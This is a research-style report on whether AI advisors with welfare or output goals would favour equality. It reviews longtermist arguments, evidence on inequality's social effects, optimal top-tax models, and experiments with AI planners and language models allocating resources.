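Beckstead (2013) argues in his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, that what matters most, in expectation, is how our actions affect the path of civilisation over millions of years or more. Even an ordinary good deed has indirect effects. If someone cures a child's blindness, the child grows up to be more productive, the parents have more time, and other people benefit in turn. If such effects compound as economies do, they could eventually outweigh the benefit to the child.

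Rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects than saving one in a poor country. Beckstead therefore wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving the life in the rich country is substantially more important, other things being equal. Many readers find this conclusion disturbing. An advisor with a welfare goal and a very low discount rate could reason the same way about money and favour people who are already well off.

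But other things are seldom equal. If saving a life costs 100 times as much in a rich country, the total benefit per life must be more than 100 times as large there for the money to do more good. The claim is also about saving lives, and transfers of money could have different effects. Gifts to poor people can have large ripple effects too, as the Kenyan cash trial showed.

The ripple effects of growth could be harmful. Beckstead estimates that moving through the next century a year faster might slightly reduce the risk of a nuclear war that ends humanity. He multiplies four probabilities of 1 per cent to get a reduction in risk of one in 100 million. Since he expects humanity to last at least 10 billion years, this adds 100 expected years of civilisation, but he accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years. For comparison, at the mean growth effect, the one-point cut would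 put an economy growing by 2 per cent a year a little under a year ahead after a century, and nobody knows whether that would make the far future better or worse.

Beckstead's reasoning also undermines the case for putting growth first. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation, while humanity could speed up its progress by a few decades at best. He therefore ranks changes in civilisation's long-run path above faster development, except where faster development itself changes that path. Wiblin asks Cowen why he focuses on faster growth instead of making sure that civilisation survives. Cowen replies that growth and stability usually go together, since a country that stays poor may be conquered. An advisor that neglected equality for the sake of the far future might have to neglect growth for the same reason.

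In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney question how many choices such arguments cover. They think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. The expansive form, which needs further argument, holds that there are many ways to improve the far future and that these determine the value of our options in nearly every choice. They reach no firm conclusion about which form is more plausible. If the minimal form is right, an advisor could put the far future first when planning for pandemics and still judge a tax credit by its effects over a few decades.

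Beckstead doesn't claim great confidence in his thesis, and says that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach. He writes only about how good the consequences are, leaving aside justice and special obligations.

### What more evidence is worth

Without further evidence, the welfare-goal advisor recommends the cut everywhere. If it could learn the true growth effect in each setting first, it would leave out the settings where the cut does harm. The value of the evidence is the average harm it avoids:

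value = s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the cut's benefit across settings, z is the average benefit divided by s, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, s is 0.066 and z is 0.47, so the value is 0.066 × (0.358 − 0.467 × 0.320), or 0.0137. The table gives both quantities as equivalent permanent rises in everyone's income.

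| Discount rate | Average benefit of the cut | Extra benefit from knowing the growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 20% |

An impatient advisor has little reason to pay for more research, because the results would rarely change its recommendation. A very patient advisor would gain slightly more from knowing the growth effect than from the policy itself, assuming the change in growth is permanent. The same is true of an output-goal advisor, since the cut adds an average of 0.016 percentage points to yearly growth and knowing when not to make it would add another 0.019.

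An advisor can easily get some useful evidence by adding the meta-analysis's shift for high-income countries to the meta-analysis's mean, which gives a rough figure of +0.008 for a rich country. With that figure, an output-goal advisor would now oppose the cut on average, and so would a welfare-goal advisor that discounts at 0.1 per cent. A welfare-goal advisor that discounts at 1 per cent would still recommend it.

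The advisor would learn almost nothing from watching growth after the cut. If a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the advisor would need about 900 years of data to measure average growth with a standard error of 0.066 percentage points. It would learn more from outcomes that respond sooner and vary less, such as whether poor families keep their children in school longer or whether business owners invest less.

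### When to start small

If the government can reverse a policy, the advisor can recommend it before the evidence is available. Suppose the country makes the cut for T years and then reverses it, and any gain or loss of income through growth in those years is permanent. With a discount rate d, the trial has a share 1 − e^(−dT) of the permanent cut's value, whether that value is positive or negative. If d is 1 per cent, a ten-year trial of a harmful cut does about a tenth of the harm of a permanent one.

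Suppose also that the advisors will learn the exact growth effect in ten years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, an irreversible cut now is worth as much, on average, as a permanent 3.1 per cent rise in income. Waiting ten years to decide is worth 4.1 per cent, and making a reversible cut now and reconsidering it in ten years is worth 4.4 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, waiting is worth only 1.1 per cent, less than the 1.8 per cent from acting at once. So the patient advisor should wait for the evidence if the policy is irreversible, but neither advisor should delay a policy that the government can easily undo.

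Another reason for a mild policy is that the first points of redistribution do the most good. Suppose the advisor knew that inequality helped growth, with an effect of +0.05, and discounted at 5 per cent. Each point would then have to add at least 0.01 to average log income to be worthwhile. The advisor would recommend lowering the Gini from 40 to only 29, and would stop sooner if leaks grew with the tax rate.

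A mild policy is not always the cautious choice. If no useful evidence is coming, keeping the policy mild mostly reduces its expected benefit. A temporary trial can also mislead, because people may respond differently to a tax they expect to end, for example by postponing income until it does. And some policies take decades to work. If a school grant were ended after ten years because growth hadn't risen, many of the children it helped would not yet have started work.

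## Effects of inequality on well-being, health and politics

An advisor with a welfare goal also has to count effects of inequality that GDP doesn't measure. Living among much richer people might make someone anxious, or more likely to be robbed, even if their own income stays the same. These effects would add to the direct benefit of equality in step 2, which depends only on each person's own income. An advisor with an output goal would count them only to the extent that they changed the country's output.

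### The Spirit Level and the 2025 meta-analysis

In *The Spirit Level* (2009), the British epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett argued that among rich countries, the more unequal ones have worse health, more mental illness, more violence and less trust. *From Unmet Basic Needs to Mental Distress* gives the usual explanation, which is that income gaps make people more aware of rank and more anxious about their status. Stats and Society's *The inequality book that shaped a decade is coming apart* notes that critics soon objected to the charts in *The Spirit Level* because they compared 23 countries without allowing for other differences between them. The book also cited more careful studies.

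Early meta-analyses gave some support to the claim about mental health. *Income inequality and mental illness-related morbidity and resilience* pooled nine studies and found that inequality was associated with slightly more mental illness (0.06 standard deviations) and more depressive symptoms (0.12). A 2022 review by Tibber and colleagues, cited in *Perspectives in poverty and mental health*, covered 42 studies with 7.7 million participants and also linked inequality to worse mental health.

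In November 2025, *Nature* published a much larger meta-analysis by Nicolas Sommet, a social psychologist at the University of Lausanne, and four colleagues. It covers 168 studies and more than 11 million participants. The team asked other researchers for unpublished results to reduce publication bias, and ran 1,536 alternative versions of the analysis, according to the LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026). They also repeated the analysis with data from the Gallup World Poll, which surveyed about two million people in more than 150 countries between 2005 and 2021.

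On average, people in more unequal places did not report lower life satisfaction or happiness. *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well-being* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Sommet and colleagues, who call the average effect "practically equivalent to zero". Some studies linked inequality to poorer mental health, but small, noisy studies with large effects were over-represented among them. When the researchers corrected for this, the link shrank to essentially zero.

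About 80 per cent of the studies were judged to be at high risk of bias, but the average effect on well-being was the same whatever the quality of the study. In an earlier paper, *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, Sommet and Elliot (2022) also found effects equivalent to zero, using surveys that followed the same Americans over time as well as comparisons between counties.

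Some results differed from the average. Inequality was associated with lower well-being where inflation was high and with slightly higher well-being where inflation was low. It was also associated with poorer mental health in samples with lower average incomes. The team searched more than 500 World Bank indicators for such patterns, so these exceptions are less certain than the average results.

*Mind the gap* (2025), a study of 71 countries, found that perceived inequality predicts well-being more strongly than measured inequality does. This could mean that inequality hurts people when they notice it, or that unhappy people notice it more. An advisor can lower the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, without changing how much inequality people perceive.

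### How the advice would change

The meta-analysis does not undermine step 2 of the argument. As Conversable Economist points out, poor people report lower well-being than rich people in any society, and the dispute is about whether inequality makes them feel even worse. The direct benefit of equal shares is also hard to detect in surveys. With logarithmic well-being and lognormal incomes, as in the earlier example, cutting the Gini from 40 to 30 does as much good as raising everyone's income by 13 per cent. If doubling someone's income raises their life satisfaction by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, that cut raises average life satisfaction by only about 0.05 points.

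An advisor that had relied on *The Spirit Level* would still have to change some of its recommendations. Suppose it had assumed that each Gini point harms everyone as much as losing 1 per cent of their income. It would have accepted a permanent loss of up to about 2.5 per cent of national income to lower the Gini from 40 to 39. Without that assumption, it would accept a loss of only about 1.5 per cent, which equals the direct benefit, so it would reject a policy that costs 2 per cent.

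The change is greater for policies that take from the top without giving to the bottom. The old advisor might have supported a cap on high salaries that raised no revenue, because it expected a lower Gini to make everyone a little better off. The new advisor opposes the cap, since the people at the top lose and no one gains. Its advice on grants for poor families barely changes. Sommet likewise suggests that redistribution should focus on lifting as many people as possible out of poverty, and less on reducing relative inequality. By contrast, Olivier De Schutter and Pickett, writing in Project Syndicate a year before the meta-analysis, proposed higher taxes on corporations and the wealthy to improve well-being in unequal countries. A welfare-goal advisor could still recommend those taxes, but would have to justify them by what the revenue pays for.

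### Health, crime and trust

The evidence on physical health is similar. A review that Stats and Society describes found very small links between inequality and both self-rated health and mortality. It concluded that the available evidence "does not suggest causality", though few of the studies used natural experiments and many were at serious risk of bias.

Unequal countries could have worse average health even if inequality itself harmed no one. Suppose life expectancy is 70 for people with an income of 10, 78 for those with 30 and 80 for those with 50. Average life expectancy is then 78 if everyone has 30, but 75 if half have 10 and half have 50, although nobody's health depends on anyone else's income. A reader's comment on the Stats and Society review credits this objection to the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle, who regards the pattern as a good reason to redistribute but not as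 evidence of status anxiety. An advisor that already counts the diminishing benefits of income would count the same harm twice if it added a penalty for inequality based on comparisons between countries.

One meta-analysis of European studies found that inequality accounts for only 3 per cent of the variation in crime. A larger meta-analysis, also described by Stats and Society, put the partial correlation between inequality and crime at 0.007 to 0.123 after correcting for publication bias. Even at the top of that range, inequality accounts for 1.5 per cent of the variation in crime that other factors leave unexplained.

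A small correlation can still matter if the harm is serious enough. In his doctoral thesis, *Inequality as an Externality*, Støstad (2023) makes a rough estimate for homicide with the economist Frank Cowell. They treat the correlation between inequality and homicide across countries as wholly causal, and value each homicide prevented at $12.8 million. On these assumptions, lowering the Gini by one point reduces homicide by an amount worth about 0.07 per cent of average income. The direct benefit of lowering the Gini by one point is about twenty times as large.

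Trust is also lower in countries where the top tenth receives a larger share of income. Støstad and Cowell show this with data from the World Values Survey but warn that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. They also cite experiments in which inequality between participants affected trust and cooperation. These are better evidence of cause, but results from a laboratory game between a few people may not apply to a national tax reform.

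### The erosion of democracy

The link between inequality and politics looks stronger. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) studies democratic erosion, in which elected leaders weaken the courts, the press, the legislature and other checks on their power. Using expert ratings of these checks, Rau and Stokes counted 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, which lasted nine years on average.

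They then estimated how a democracy's chance of eroding in a given year varies with its Gini after taxes and transfers. The chance is 4 per cent at Sweden's Gini of 26.4, 8.4 per cent at the American Gini of 38.4, and 31 per cent at South Africa's, the highest of any democracy in the data. Each extra Gini point raises the odds of erosion by about 7 per cent.

The relation between inequality and democratic erosion holds in more than 100 versions of the analysis, including one with country fixed effects. National wealth gives some protection in some versions, but the age of a democracy doesn't. Rau and Stokes think that inequality works partly by polarising politics, since voters who despise the other party will forgive more from their own leader. Inequality still predicts erosion when they control for polarisation, so polarisation doesn't account for the whole relation.

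Because only 22 countries had erosion, a few unmeasured differences could still produce much of the pattern, even in the version with fixed effects. Schechtl (2025) calls the research on inequality and democratic erosion inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and measures income instead of wealth. Stats and Society reports no robust link between inequality and countries' democracy scores. But those scores measure something different from erosion, since an old democracy can have a high score while its leader is weakening the courts.

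If inequality causes democratic erosion, lowering the Gini from 40 to 39 reduces the yearly chance of erosion from about 9.5 to 8.9 per cent. Suppose a year of erosion is as bad for everyone as losing 10 per cent of their income. The lower risk is then worth about 0.06 per cent of income a year, compared with a direct benefit of 1.5 per cent. The two would be equal only if a year of erosion were as bad as losing more than 90 per cent of one's income. The calculation leaves out the chance that erosion ends in a lasting dictatorship, which could make the risk far more important to an advisor that gives weight to later generations.

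### Inequality as an externality

An externality is a harm or benefit that someone's choices bring to others and that the person has no selfish reason to consider, such as pollution. *Inequality as an externality* (Støstad and Cowell, 2024) applies the idea to inequality. Everyone's work and pay affect the income distribution, and if inequality increases crime, for example, it harms even people who don't care about others' incomes. *The power of treating inequality as an externality* (Støstad) gives the example of someone whose bicycle is stolen after a period of high inequality.

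They add one term to Mirrlees's model of optimal taxation. In the main version, a person's well-being is

consumption − cost of working − η × Gini × average income.

The Gini runs from 0 to 1, and η is the size of the externality. If η is 1, a rise of 0.01 in the Gini, or one point on the 100-point scale, harms everyone as much as losing 1 per cent of average income. Moving from Danish to American inequality, a rise of 12.5 points, would then harm a person on an average income as much as losing about 13 per cent of it. A negative η would mean inequality does more good than harm, perhaps by encouraging innovation.

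The externality affects top tax rates most because raising them reduces inequality both by taking money from the rich and by leading them to earn less. In ordinary tax theory, the drop in earnings is purely a loss because the government collects less revenue, but with the externality it is partly a gain. At lower incomes the two effects oppose each other, because a higher marginal rate there still takes money from everyone further up but also leads people in that bracket to earn less and fall further behind.

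The top rate follows from comparing these effects. Suppose the government raises the top rate t slightly, enough to collect one extra dollar if nobody changed how much they worked. Taking that dollar from the top reduces inequality, which is worth η dollars. But top earners respond by earning k/(1 − t) dollars less, where k depends on how strongly they respond and how incomes are spread at the top. The government would have collected a share t of those earnings, so it loses kt/(1 − t). The earners' own after-tax income falls by k, which reduces inequality further and is worth ηk. At the best rate the gains equal the loss:

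1 + η + ηk = kt/(1 − t).

The model ignores the consumption that top earners lose, because it gives an extra dollar almost no weight at very high incomes. With no externality, the best top rate is 63 per cent, which also raises the most revenue. This implies a k of 0.59. The table shows how the best rate changes with η. The rates for 0.07 and 0.5 are calculated from the formula, and the others are Støstad and Cowell's.

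| Size of the externality, η | Share of income lost in moving from Danish to American inequality | Best top tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | a gain of 6% | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.07 (homicide only) | 1% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 75% |
| 1 | 13% | 81% |
| 2 | 25% | 88% |

At top tax rates above 63 per cent, the government gives up revenue to reduce inequality. The best top rate also depends on which kind of inequality does the harm. If Støstad and Cowell replace the Gini with a measure that depends mostly on the highest incomes, and keep the size of the externality at their median estimate, the best top rate rises above 95 per cent.

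The value of η is the weak point. The median estimate of about 1 comes from a survey in which Swedish university students chose between imaginary societies for their grandchildren, trading average income against equality. The survey measures what the students believed or wanted, which may differ from the actual effects of inequality. The studies of crime and health suggest a smaller η, although the meta-analysis on well-being doesn't settle whether it is smaller. With an η of 1, a ten-point rise in the Gini is as bad as losing a tenth of average income. If doubling income adds 0.3 points to life satisfaction, that loss comes to less than 0.05 points on the ten-point scale. A survey could easily fail to detect an effect that small, but it would still matter a great deal for tax policy.

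The model also leaves out some of the ways top earners respond. Støstad accepts that migration and tax avoidance are good reasons not to adopt a 90 per cent tax rate. *Inequality Externalities and Optimal Top Taxation with Endogenous Entrepreneurship* (Berggren, 2026) adds business creation to the model. High top rates can then discourage people from starting companies, and the lost innovation can weaken or even reverse the case for such rates. *Externalities and the Taxation of Top Earners* concludes that top earners' effects on people lower down matter much more for tax rates than their effects on each other. An advisor would therefore need to know whether high earners mainly benefit other people, for example through inventions, or mainly gain at their expense.

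Støstad and Cowell ran the same model backwards to find what goals would make the American tax system of 2019 the best one. If its designers ignored the externality, they generally gave more weight to a dollar for the poor than to a dollar for the rich. If they believed that η was 1, they must have valued a dollar at the top as much as five at the bottom. The system redistributes too little to reflect both extra weight for the poor and an η much above 0.25. An advisor that inferred its goal from existing taxes couldn't tell from the taxes alone which combination of weights and η the designers had in mind.

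### What people believe about the effects of inequality

Lobeck and Støstad (2023), in *The Consequences of Inequality*, surveyed 6,731 Americans. About 60 per cent thought that inequality harms society overall, 76 per cent that it increases crime and 68 per cent that it reduces trust. Even Republicans were more likely to think that inequality slows growth and innovation than that it speeds them up.

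To find out whether these beliefs affect support for redistribution, Lobeck and Støstad randomly assigned people to watch short videos. Some described how inequality is associated with crime and low trust. Another, about fairness, showed wages falling behind productivity while the income share of the top 1 per cent rose. Control groups saw neutral information or no video. The most comprehensive video on the effects of inequality and the video on fairness both increased support for redistribution. From this and two other methods, Støstad concludes that beliefs about the consequences of inequality affect support somewhat less than views on fairness do, but by a similar order of magnitude.

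*Political polarization, wage inequality and preferences for redistribution* (2025) notes that telling people only how unequal incomes are had little effect in earlier experiments. Many people therefore seem to treat equality at least partly as a means, and to respond more to information about inequality's effects than about its extent.

Lobeck and Støstad also collected 160 arguments for redistribution from members of the public, half about fairness and half about consequences, and had other people rate them. The fairness arguments made people angrier. A government might therefore prefer an advisor that argues from consequences, but those arguments are easier to refute. The videos relied on correlations, and the research on crime suggests that much of what viewers concluded from them was exaggerated. An AI advisor trained on people's support for redistribution would learn their factual mistakes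 along with their values, and could keep favouring equality for reasons the evidence no longer supports.

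## AI planners trained to maximise a total

To learn what an AI system would do with an aggregate goal, researchers can give it one and see how it divides things up. Studies of economies and societies can't show this. In the most direct test so far, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI planner to share out a common pool among groups of four people playing for real money.

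The planner was rewarded only for the sum of what the players kept. Koster and colleagues describe this as social welfare, but it was an output goal, because a point counted the same whoever got it. Diminishing marginal utility therefore gave the planner no reason to share equally, and any such reason had to come from step 3 of the argument.

### The common-pool game

The pool starts at 200 points, which is also the most it can hold. In each round, the planner divides the pool among the players, who keep part of what they receive as earnings and return the rest. The returned points grow by 40 per cent and go back into the pool. If the pool empties, it can't recover. The game lasts 40 rounds, but the players don't know that.

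A group can keep the pool full by returning five sevenths of what it receives, because 200 × 5/7 × 1.4 = 200. Together, the players then earn 57 points a round. Each player is tempted to return less and rely on the others.

Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three fixed rules. The equal rule gives each player a quarter of the pool. The proportional rule divides it according to each player's share of the points returned in the last round, and the mixed rule averages the other two. An earlier version of the study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), shows a sample round in which the players return 42 points, which grow to 58.8. The last two columns show how two of the rules would divide those points.

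| Player | Received | Returned | Next share, equal rule | Next share, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 14.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 14.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 28 | 14.7 | 39.2 |

Under the proportional rule, players 2 and 3 are now out for good, since someone who receives nothing has nothing to return.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate the people in 537 earlier games, then trained the planner on these imitations because training it on live players would have taken far too long. They then tested the planner on new people, with 40 groups for the planner and 40 for each rule.

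### A larger total and fewer people shut out

The planner's groups earned about 150 per cent more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the three fixed rules. The table shows how equally earnings were spread among the players and how many games survived. The planner's last figure is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Who divided the pool | Gini of earnings | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
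|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed rule | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional rule | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| AI planner | just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% |

The equal and mixed rules had the lowest Gini coefficients, mainly because the pool usually ran out and everyone earned little. Earnings under the planner were less equal than under either of these rules, but much more equal than under the proportional rule. Among the planner's games that lasted, those with higher earnings tended to be more equal (the correlation between earnings and the Gini was −0.5). Under the proportional rule, games with higher earnings tended to be less equal.

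The planner punished free riders. It typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. An excluded player can't contribute, so a permanent ban loses everything that player might have returned later, while a short one still penalises free riding.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the planner could give the excluded player's share to someone else. One player who received all 200 points and returned five sevenths of them would generate the same 57 points a round as four players. The planner's games also lasted to the end only slightly more often than those under the proportional rule, so most of the difference in earnings must have arisen while the games were still running.

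A figure in the 2024 version suggests that equality raised the total partly because a player left alone with the pool, in simulations, returned more than was needed to fill it. If this player returned 170 of 200 points, the 170 would grow to 238, but the pool holds only 200, so about 27 of the points returned would be wasted. When all four players were active under the AI planner, they returned close to the ideal amount. If lone players had judged their returns perfectly, the planner would have had much less reason to bring anyone back.

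### Equal shares when the pool was full

The planner divided the pool fairly equally when it was large and concentrated it on fewer players when it was small. To check that pool size caused this, the researchers gave the planner false readings of the pool's size in simulated games. When the reading was 90 per cent too low, the planner behaved much like the proportional rule, and when the reading was too high, it shared more equally.

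This planner shared points least equally when they were scarce. If the points were food, a welfare goal would favour sharing more equally during a shortage. The planner also sometimes gave nothing to players who had returned a sizeable amount in the previous round.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this pattern. It mixes the equal and proportional rules, and the weight on equal shares is

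w = (points in the pool / 200)²².

The weight is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 at 190 points and 0.10 at 180. Below about 150 points, the rule is practically proportional. The exponent is so high because people readmitted to a small pool get shares that are too small for them to take a real part in the game.

In a second experiment, the simple rule produced about the same total as the planner, with a lower Gini coefficient. Shares could therefore have been more equal than under the planner with little or no loss in the total. A planner trained only to maximise the total isn't rewarded for choosing the more equal of two policies with the same total.

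The researchers next retrained the planner on a larger set of games and tested it against the simple handwritten rule, with 80 groups each. The new planner produced higher total earnings than the rule but less equal shares. In simulations, adding a penalty for inequality to its reward made shares more equal and reduced earnings.

Players clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. But they had read how the rule worked, whereas they had read only the planner's aim, which was for all players to make as much money as possible. They may therefore have preferred the rule partly because they could follow its decisions.

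The planner kept its advantage over the proportional rule even when players had experience with the game. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though this time the researchers told players under that rule exactly how much they could keep without shrinking the pool.

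### Planners trained on votes or cooperation

Some earlier planners also redistributed, but had different goals. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner trained to win votes. Four players could pay coins into a fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the planner paid it out. In some games, one player received 10 coins a round and the others 2 each.

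Suppose the rich player puts in 5 coins and the others put in 2 each, and the fund grows from 11 to 17.6. If everyone gets back their own contribution with growth, the rich player receives 8 and the others 3.2 each. If payouts instead depend on the fraction of their coins each player gave, the rich player receives 2.5 and the others 5 each. The planner's policy was close to the second rule, except that it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins.

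The AI planner won 66 per cent of the votes against an equal split, 61 per cent against payouts based on contributions and 54.5 per cent against payouts based on the fraction given. In the most unequal games, it had no clear lead over payouts based on the fraction given. A count of votes is also a total, but voters can reward a planner for being fair, so the result doesn't show that maximising money leads to equality.

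The study also shows that a planner can go wrong if its training misrepresents how people behave. The researchers trained a second planner on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mainly the three poorer ones. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left the whole group with less, and 57 per cent of voters preferred the original planner.

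In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner to increase cooperation in groups of 16 people. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 for each neighbour in the network and gave that neighbour 0.10, so each act of cooperation raised the group's total. The planner could only recommend making or breaking links. By the last round, inequality was low in the planner's groups and 78 per cent of their players were cooperating, compared with 43 per cent in groups whose links never changed.

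This planner was gentler with free riders. It suggested they move to small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, and on average free riders never earned less than cooperators. Both this planner and the common-pool planner used whatever treatment got free riders to contribute again, which depended on the game.

### Less equal results from newer systems

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Qin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extend the common-pool game to networks of 50 simulated agents. Each agent shares several small pools with its neighbours and tends to copy neighbours who are doing better. An agent whose resources fall below a threshold can't contribute. The planner's reward is the agents' average resources, with no term for inequality.

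Equal division again led to collapse, and proportional division produced a Gini of about 0.65. On networks where a few agents have many links, the planner achieved nearly full cooperation with a Gini of about 0.3. This is close to the 0.28 that would result if everyone cooperated and every pool were divided equally. Some inequality would remain in that case because well-connected agents draw on more pools.

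But this planner needed imitation to find its policy. Training succeeded in seven of eight runs when the planner began by imitating a set of rules that included one based on Koster and colleagues' pool-size rule. Without that rule, or without the imitation, all eight runs failed. The planner stopped imitating halfway through training, so training on the total was enough to sustain and refine a fairly equal policy, though not to discover it.

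Qin and colleagues also tested the policy on new networks for 20,000 steps, after training it on games of 200 steps. On two of the four types of network, cooperation eventually declined and inequality rose markedly. They warn that a low Gini coefficient is "not mathematically guaranteed" by the reward, because the average can be high even when a few agents hold most of the resources.

On networks where everyone has the same number of links, the planner responded to scarcity in nearly the opposite way to Koster and colleagues' planner. In the poorest neighbourhoods, its policy was roughly 40 per cent equal division, compared with about 4 per cent in slightly richer ones. Helping the poorest agents kept them above the threshold for contributing. Whether a planner with an output goal shares more equally in good times or in bad therefore depends on when equal sharing keeps more people productive.

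Some systems reach a high total with very unequal shares. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) studied groups of artificial agents. The groups had no planner, and each agent's reward depended partly on how the others were doing. In a game about harvesting apples without exhausting the supply, the agents that could see one another's true rewards produced the most, but almost all of the extra production went to a single agent.

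Mohamed and colleagues report that the most productive arrangements often leave one agent with almost nothing. In another of their games, some agents have to pull a lever, at a loss to themselves, so that others can leave a room. The total is the same whether the same agents pull it every time or they all take turns. The agents began to take turns only when the researchers added a running record of past gains that gave less weight to the gains of whoever was ahead.

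But high production doesn't require such unequal shares. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares agents trained on the group's total with agents trained on a goal that favours fairer shares. In a similar harvesting game, the agents trained for fairness shared the apples more equally, as measured by the Gini coefficient, and collected slightly more of them. The agents trained on the total had evidently not found the best policy even for their own goal, so a system can fail to learn to use a benefit of equality that exists.

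### People who add nothing to the total

In the common-pool study, some of the equality was built in before training. The planner's neural network treats players with the same history alike, so it has to make equal offers in the first round. Everyone's returns also grow at the same rate. If one player's returns grew by 60 per cent instead of 40, giving that player the whole pool could produce 75 points a round instead of 57, and a planner trained to maximise output would be rewarded for it.

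Real people could also behave differently from players in a short online game. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, points out that models that imitate people can be unreliable in situations unlike their training data. People who know that their choices will train a planner may also try to manipulate it. The review also covers the AI Economist, a tax planner whose reward directly included equality, and reports that researchers in the field don't consider such systems ready for real policy.

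The bigger gap is that every player in Koster and colleagues' game could contribute. Suppose one of the four players can never return anything and the other three always return five sevenths of what they receive. If the planner gives 10 points from a full pool to the player who can't contribute, the group earns 7.1 points more in that round. But the pool falls to 190 and stays there, so the group earns 2.9 points less in every later round. A gift in the first round leaves the group about 104 points worse off by round 40. The gift raises the total only if the planner makes it in one of the last three rounds.

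The other three players could make up for the gift by returning a larger fraction of their shares. The total would then be the same with or without the gift, so a planner that maximises the total would still have no reason to make it. A planner with a welfare goal would have a reason to make the gift under the square-root or logarithmic rule, even though the fourth player never returns anything.

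## How language models divide resources and judge redistribution

The planners in the common-pool experiments had a single reward, so researchers knew which total they were pursuing. The AI advisors that people consult are language models, whose training on human writing and ratings gives them no single stated total to maximise. If such a model favours equal shares, it may be repeating arguments from its training text, matching its raters' preferences or following the wording of a question. It may also have learned that equality helps the economy, and only in that case would its concern for equality be instrumental.

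### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models play the mayor of a small town. The mayor hands out tasks one at a time to twelve workers, smaller language models of very different ability. Workers earn a commission for every task they receive, even if they fail at it, so handing out tasks also distributes income. After each assignment, the mayor sees every worker's record, the return so far (tasks solved per unit of computing cost), and the Gini coefficient of the tasks handed out. The researchers ran 63 games of 50 tasks and grouped the tasks so that the same workers were best throughout a game. A mayor therefore can't get the highest return while giving workers equal shares.

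Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, meaning they put the group's productivity ahead of equality. In this report's terms, that would be an output goal, because the return ignores how much a commission benefits the worker who gets it. The table compares some of the models with three simple rules.

| Who assigned the tasks | Gini of tasks received | Return |
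|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.04 | 39 |
| Rule: a worker chosen at random | 0.18 | 34 |
| Rule: one of the workers with the best return so far | 0.75 | 122 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.36 | 48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.41 | 54 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.55 | 69 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.59 | 44 |

All 20 models shared the work less equally than random assignment did. A mayor that gave up equality for the sake of output should have a high return, but no model reached even 60 per cent of the simple efficiency rule's return. Grok-4 did worse than the "fewest tasks" rule on both equality and return. Shi and colleagues also score each mayor overall by multiplying its return by 1 minus the Gini. The efficiency rule and the "fewest tasks" rule both beat every model on this score, and random assignment beat 15 of the 20.

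Much of the inequality looks like poor judgement. At the start of a game the mayor receives each worker's standard test scores, and some models kept relying on those scores after the workers' actual results had come in. The number of tasks Grok-4 gave a worker correlated at 0.88 with the worker's initial scores but only 0.26 with its actual return. The most capable workers may also be expensive to run. If so, a mayor that prioritised solving each task would produce unequal shares and a poor return, without maximising anything the researchers measured.

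The instructions also told every mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently". Any equality the models produced could have come from following that instruction, so the experiment can't show whether they valued equality as a means or as an end.

Shi and colleagues then tried to make ten of the models fairer by adding to the prompt. One addition threatened the mayor with dismissal for being unfair, and another promised that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. Each lowered the Gini by 0.08 on average and the return by 6 or 7 points. Two milder additions, which appealed to justice or to the team's shared values, lowered the Gini by only 0.02 or 0.03. The researchers infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. However, the threat and the promise both began with "You must be fair", and the milder additions contained no such order, which alone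 might explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 changed most under the threat: its Gini fell by 0.23 and its return by 18 points. But none of the ten models produced results as equal as those of random assignment.

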